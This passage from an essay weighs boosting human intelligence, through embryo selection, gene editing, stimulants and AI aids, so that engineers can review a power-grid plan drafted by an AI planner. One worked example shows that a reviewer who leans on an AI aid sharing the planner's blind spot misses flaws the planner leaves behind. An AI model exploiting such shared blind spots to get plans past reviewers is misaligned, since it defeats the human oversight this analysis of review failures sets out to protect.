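where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, i is how far the best of the embryos lies above their average in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The √½ is there because siblings vary less than unrelated people. With ten embryos, i is about 1.54 and r is √0.12, or about 0.35, so the gain is about 6 IQ points per generation. The true gain would probably be smaller, because part of a score's accuracy comes from differences between families' circumstances, which don't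 distinguish one sibling from another.

Benson-Tilsen wants much larger gains. He would select among cells over many rounds in a laboratory before making an embryo, which avoids waiting a generation between rounds. By his estimate, raising the polygenic score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. However, a healthy child can develop only if the cells have the right pattern of the chemical marks that control which genes are active, and nobody yet knows how to give such cells that pattern.

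His goal is many people with an IQ of about 205, which is seven standard deviations above average and would occur naturally in one person in a trillion. At the same rate of gain, reaching that IQ would require raising the score by 21 standard deviations, unless the scores become more predictive or the parents are already exceptional. It also depends on small genetic effects continuing to add up far beyond the range of anyone who has ever lived.

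This route is too slow for any plan now under review, since a child conceived in late 2026 would turn 25 in 2052. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid this wait. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, though this is his own estimate and not a trial result. But it is hard to get the editing molecules into enough brain cells, the molecules can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes act during childhood.

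### Aids outside the head

External aids already have the largest measured effect, and they work immediately. Wessendorf rates the best chess programs, which run on a phone, at about 3,400 Elo and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, at 2,840. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score about 4% against such a program. Stimulants would add only about 20 to 40 Elo points for a player who otherwise scored 50%.

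But an aid can improve someone's results without improving their judgement. Igors Rausis, a Latvian grandmaster, gained more than 200 rating points after the age of 50, an unusually large rise. Officials then caught him analysing a game on his phone, and he lost his title. His rating had stopped measuring his own skill. If a reviewer relies on an aid, her test scores could likewise stop measuring her own understanding.

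A reviewer who relies on an AI aid also stops being an independent check if the aid has the same weaknesses as the planner. Suppose the planner's draft plans contain 100 flaws, 20 of them in a blind spot it shares with the aid. The aid finds 90% of the other 80, and an engineer working alone finds 60% of flaws of any kind. An engineer who always follows the aid finds 72 flaws but misses all 20 in the blind spot, while one working alone finds 60, including 12 of those 20.

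But the planner will presumably check its own drafts before anyone sees them. If it checks as well as the aid does, it removes 72 flaws, leaving eight ordinary ones and the 20 in the blind spot. The engineer who follows the aid then finds at most seven of those 28, while the one working alone finds about 17. This is because the aid makes an engineer worse at finding flaws in the blind spot, and the planner has already removed most of the ordinary flaws that the aid helps her find.

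The reviewer could keep some independence by writing down her verdict before consulting the aid. She could also use it for tasks whose results she can check, such as finding records or repeating a calculation, and make the judgement herself.

### Whether capacity is the bottleneck

An engineer with a higher IQ would still not know what Q is until somebody taught her or she worked it out. Even the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero solved nearly twice as many puzzles after their lessons as before.

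Supporters of amplification could answer that a capable enough person wouldn't need a teacher. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from little evidence, decades before satellites made its effects obvious. But many physicists who could never have discovered the theory have since learned it. Extra capacity therefore matters most if nobody can explain the concept, or if it is too complicated for any unaided person to hold in mind.

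Higher mental ability seems to make learning easier. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported in 1998 that general mental ability correlates at about 0.56 with performance in job training. If that relationship were entirely causal, an extra 6 IQ points would improve training results by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small gain to wait 25 years for.

Other evidence suggests that differences in learning speed are smaller than they look. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million answers by students using practice software. After lessons but before practice, the stronger half got about 75% right and the weaker half about 55%. Each practice question then raised the log odds of a correct answer by about 0.1 in both halves, where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). At that rate, the stronger half would reach 80% after about three more questions and the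 weaker half after about 12.

The stronger students finished sooner mainly because they started ahead. They may have gained some of that lead by learning more in the lessons, so the study doesn't show that everyone learns equally fast. It also compared students by course results, not intelligence tests. Still, it suggests that what reviewers already know can matter as much as raw ability. An operator can apply this finding this year by first teaching the engineers who know the most about grid stability.

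### Objections and replies

Some critics think amplified people could be dangerous themselves. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) considers a successor species with IQs of 300 or more and argues that aligning it looks harder than aligning AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they want only modest increases, made slowly, in people who are already visibly kind. The two sides are partly talking about different amounts of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen stops at seven standard deviations because going further would add unnecessary risk.

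Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen accepts that many could end up doing so, but argues that more of them would see the danger, and that changing a society that rewards such work also takes intelligence. However, if smarter people joined AI companies before anyone had fixed the incentives, they could make matters worse.

Adults can agree to take a drug or have an implant, although an engineer whose colleagues all take stimulants may not feel free to refuse. Embryo selection happens without the child's consent. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity. That may benefit the child, but the child still hasn't consented, and might not want to work on the alignment problem they were conceived to help solve.

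Everyone on the grid benefits from a better decision, so enhancing a reviewer raises less concern about fairness than enhancing a chess player, whose advantage is an opponent's loss. Chess authorities ban several stimulants partly for that reason. Unequal access is more serious when the gains are large and lasting. Benson-Tilsen very roughly estimates that one form of laboratory selection would cost $100,000. He agrees that a minority could use such technology to escape society's control, and says that amplification would spread power only if it were widely available.

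Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab by the amplified group, and would rely on careful selection and well-designed institutions to prevent one. Even if the amplified reviewers were honest, they might approve a plan for reasons that ordinary engineers couldn't follow, and the operator would again have to trust a judgement it couldn't check. The reviewers might be easier to question than an AI, but they would still have to teach the plan's concepts to other people.
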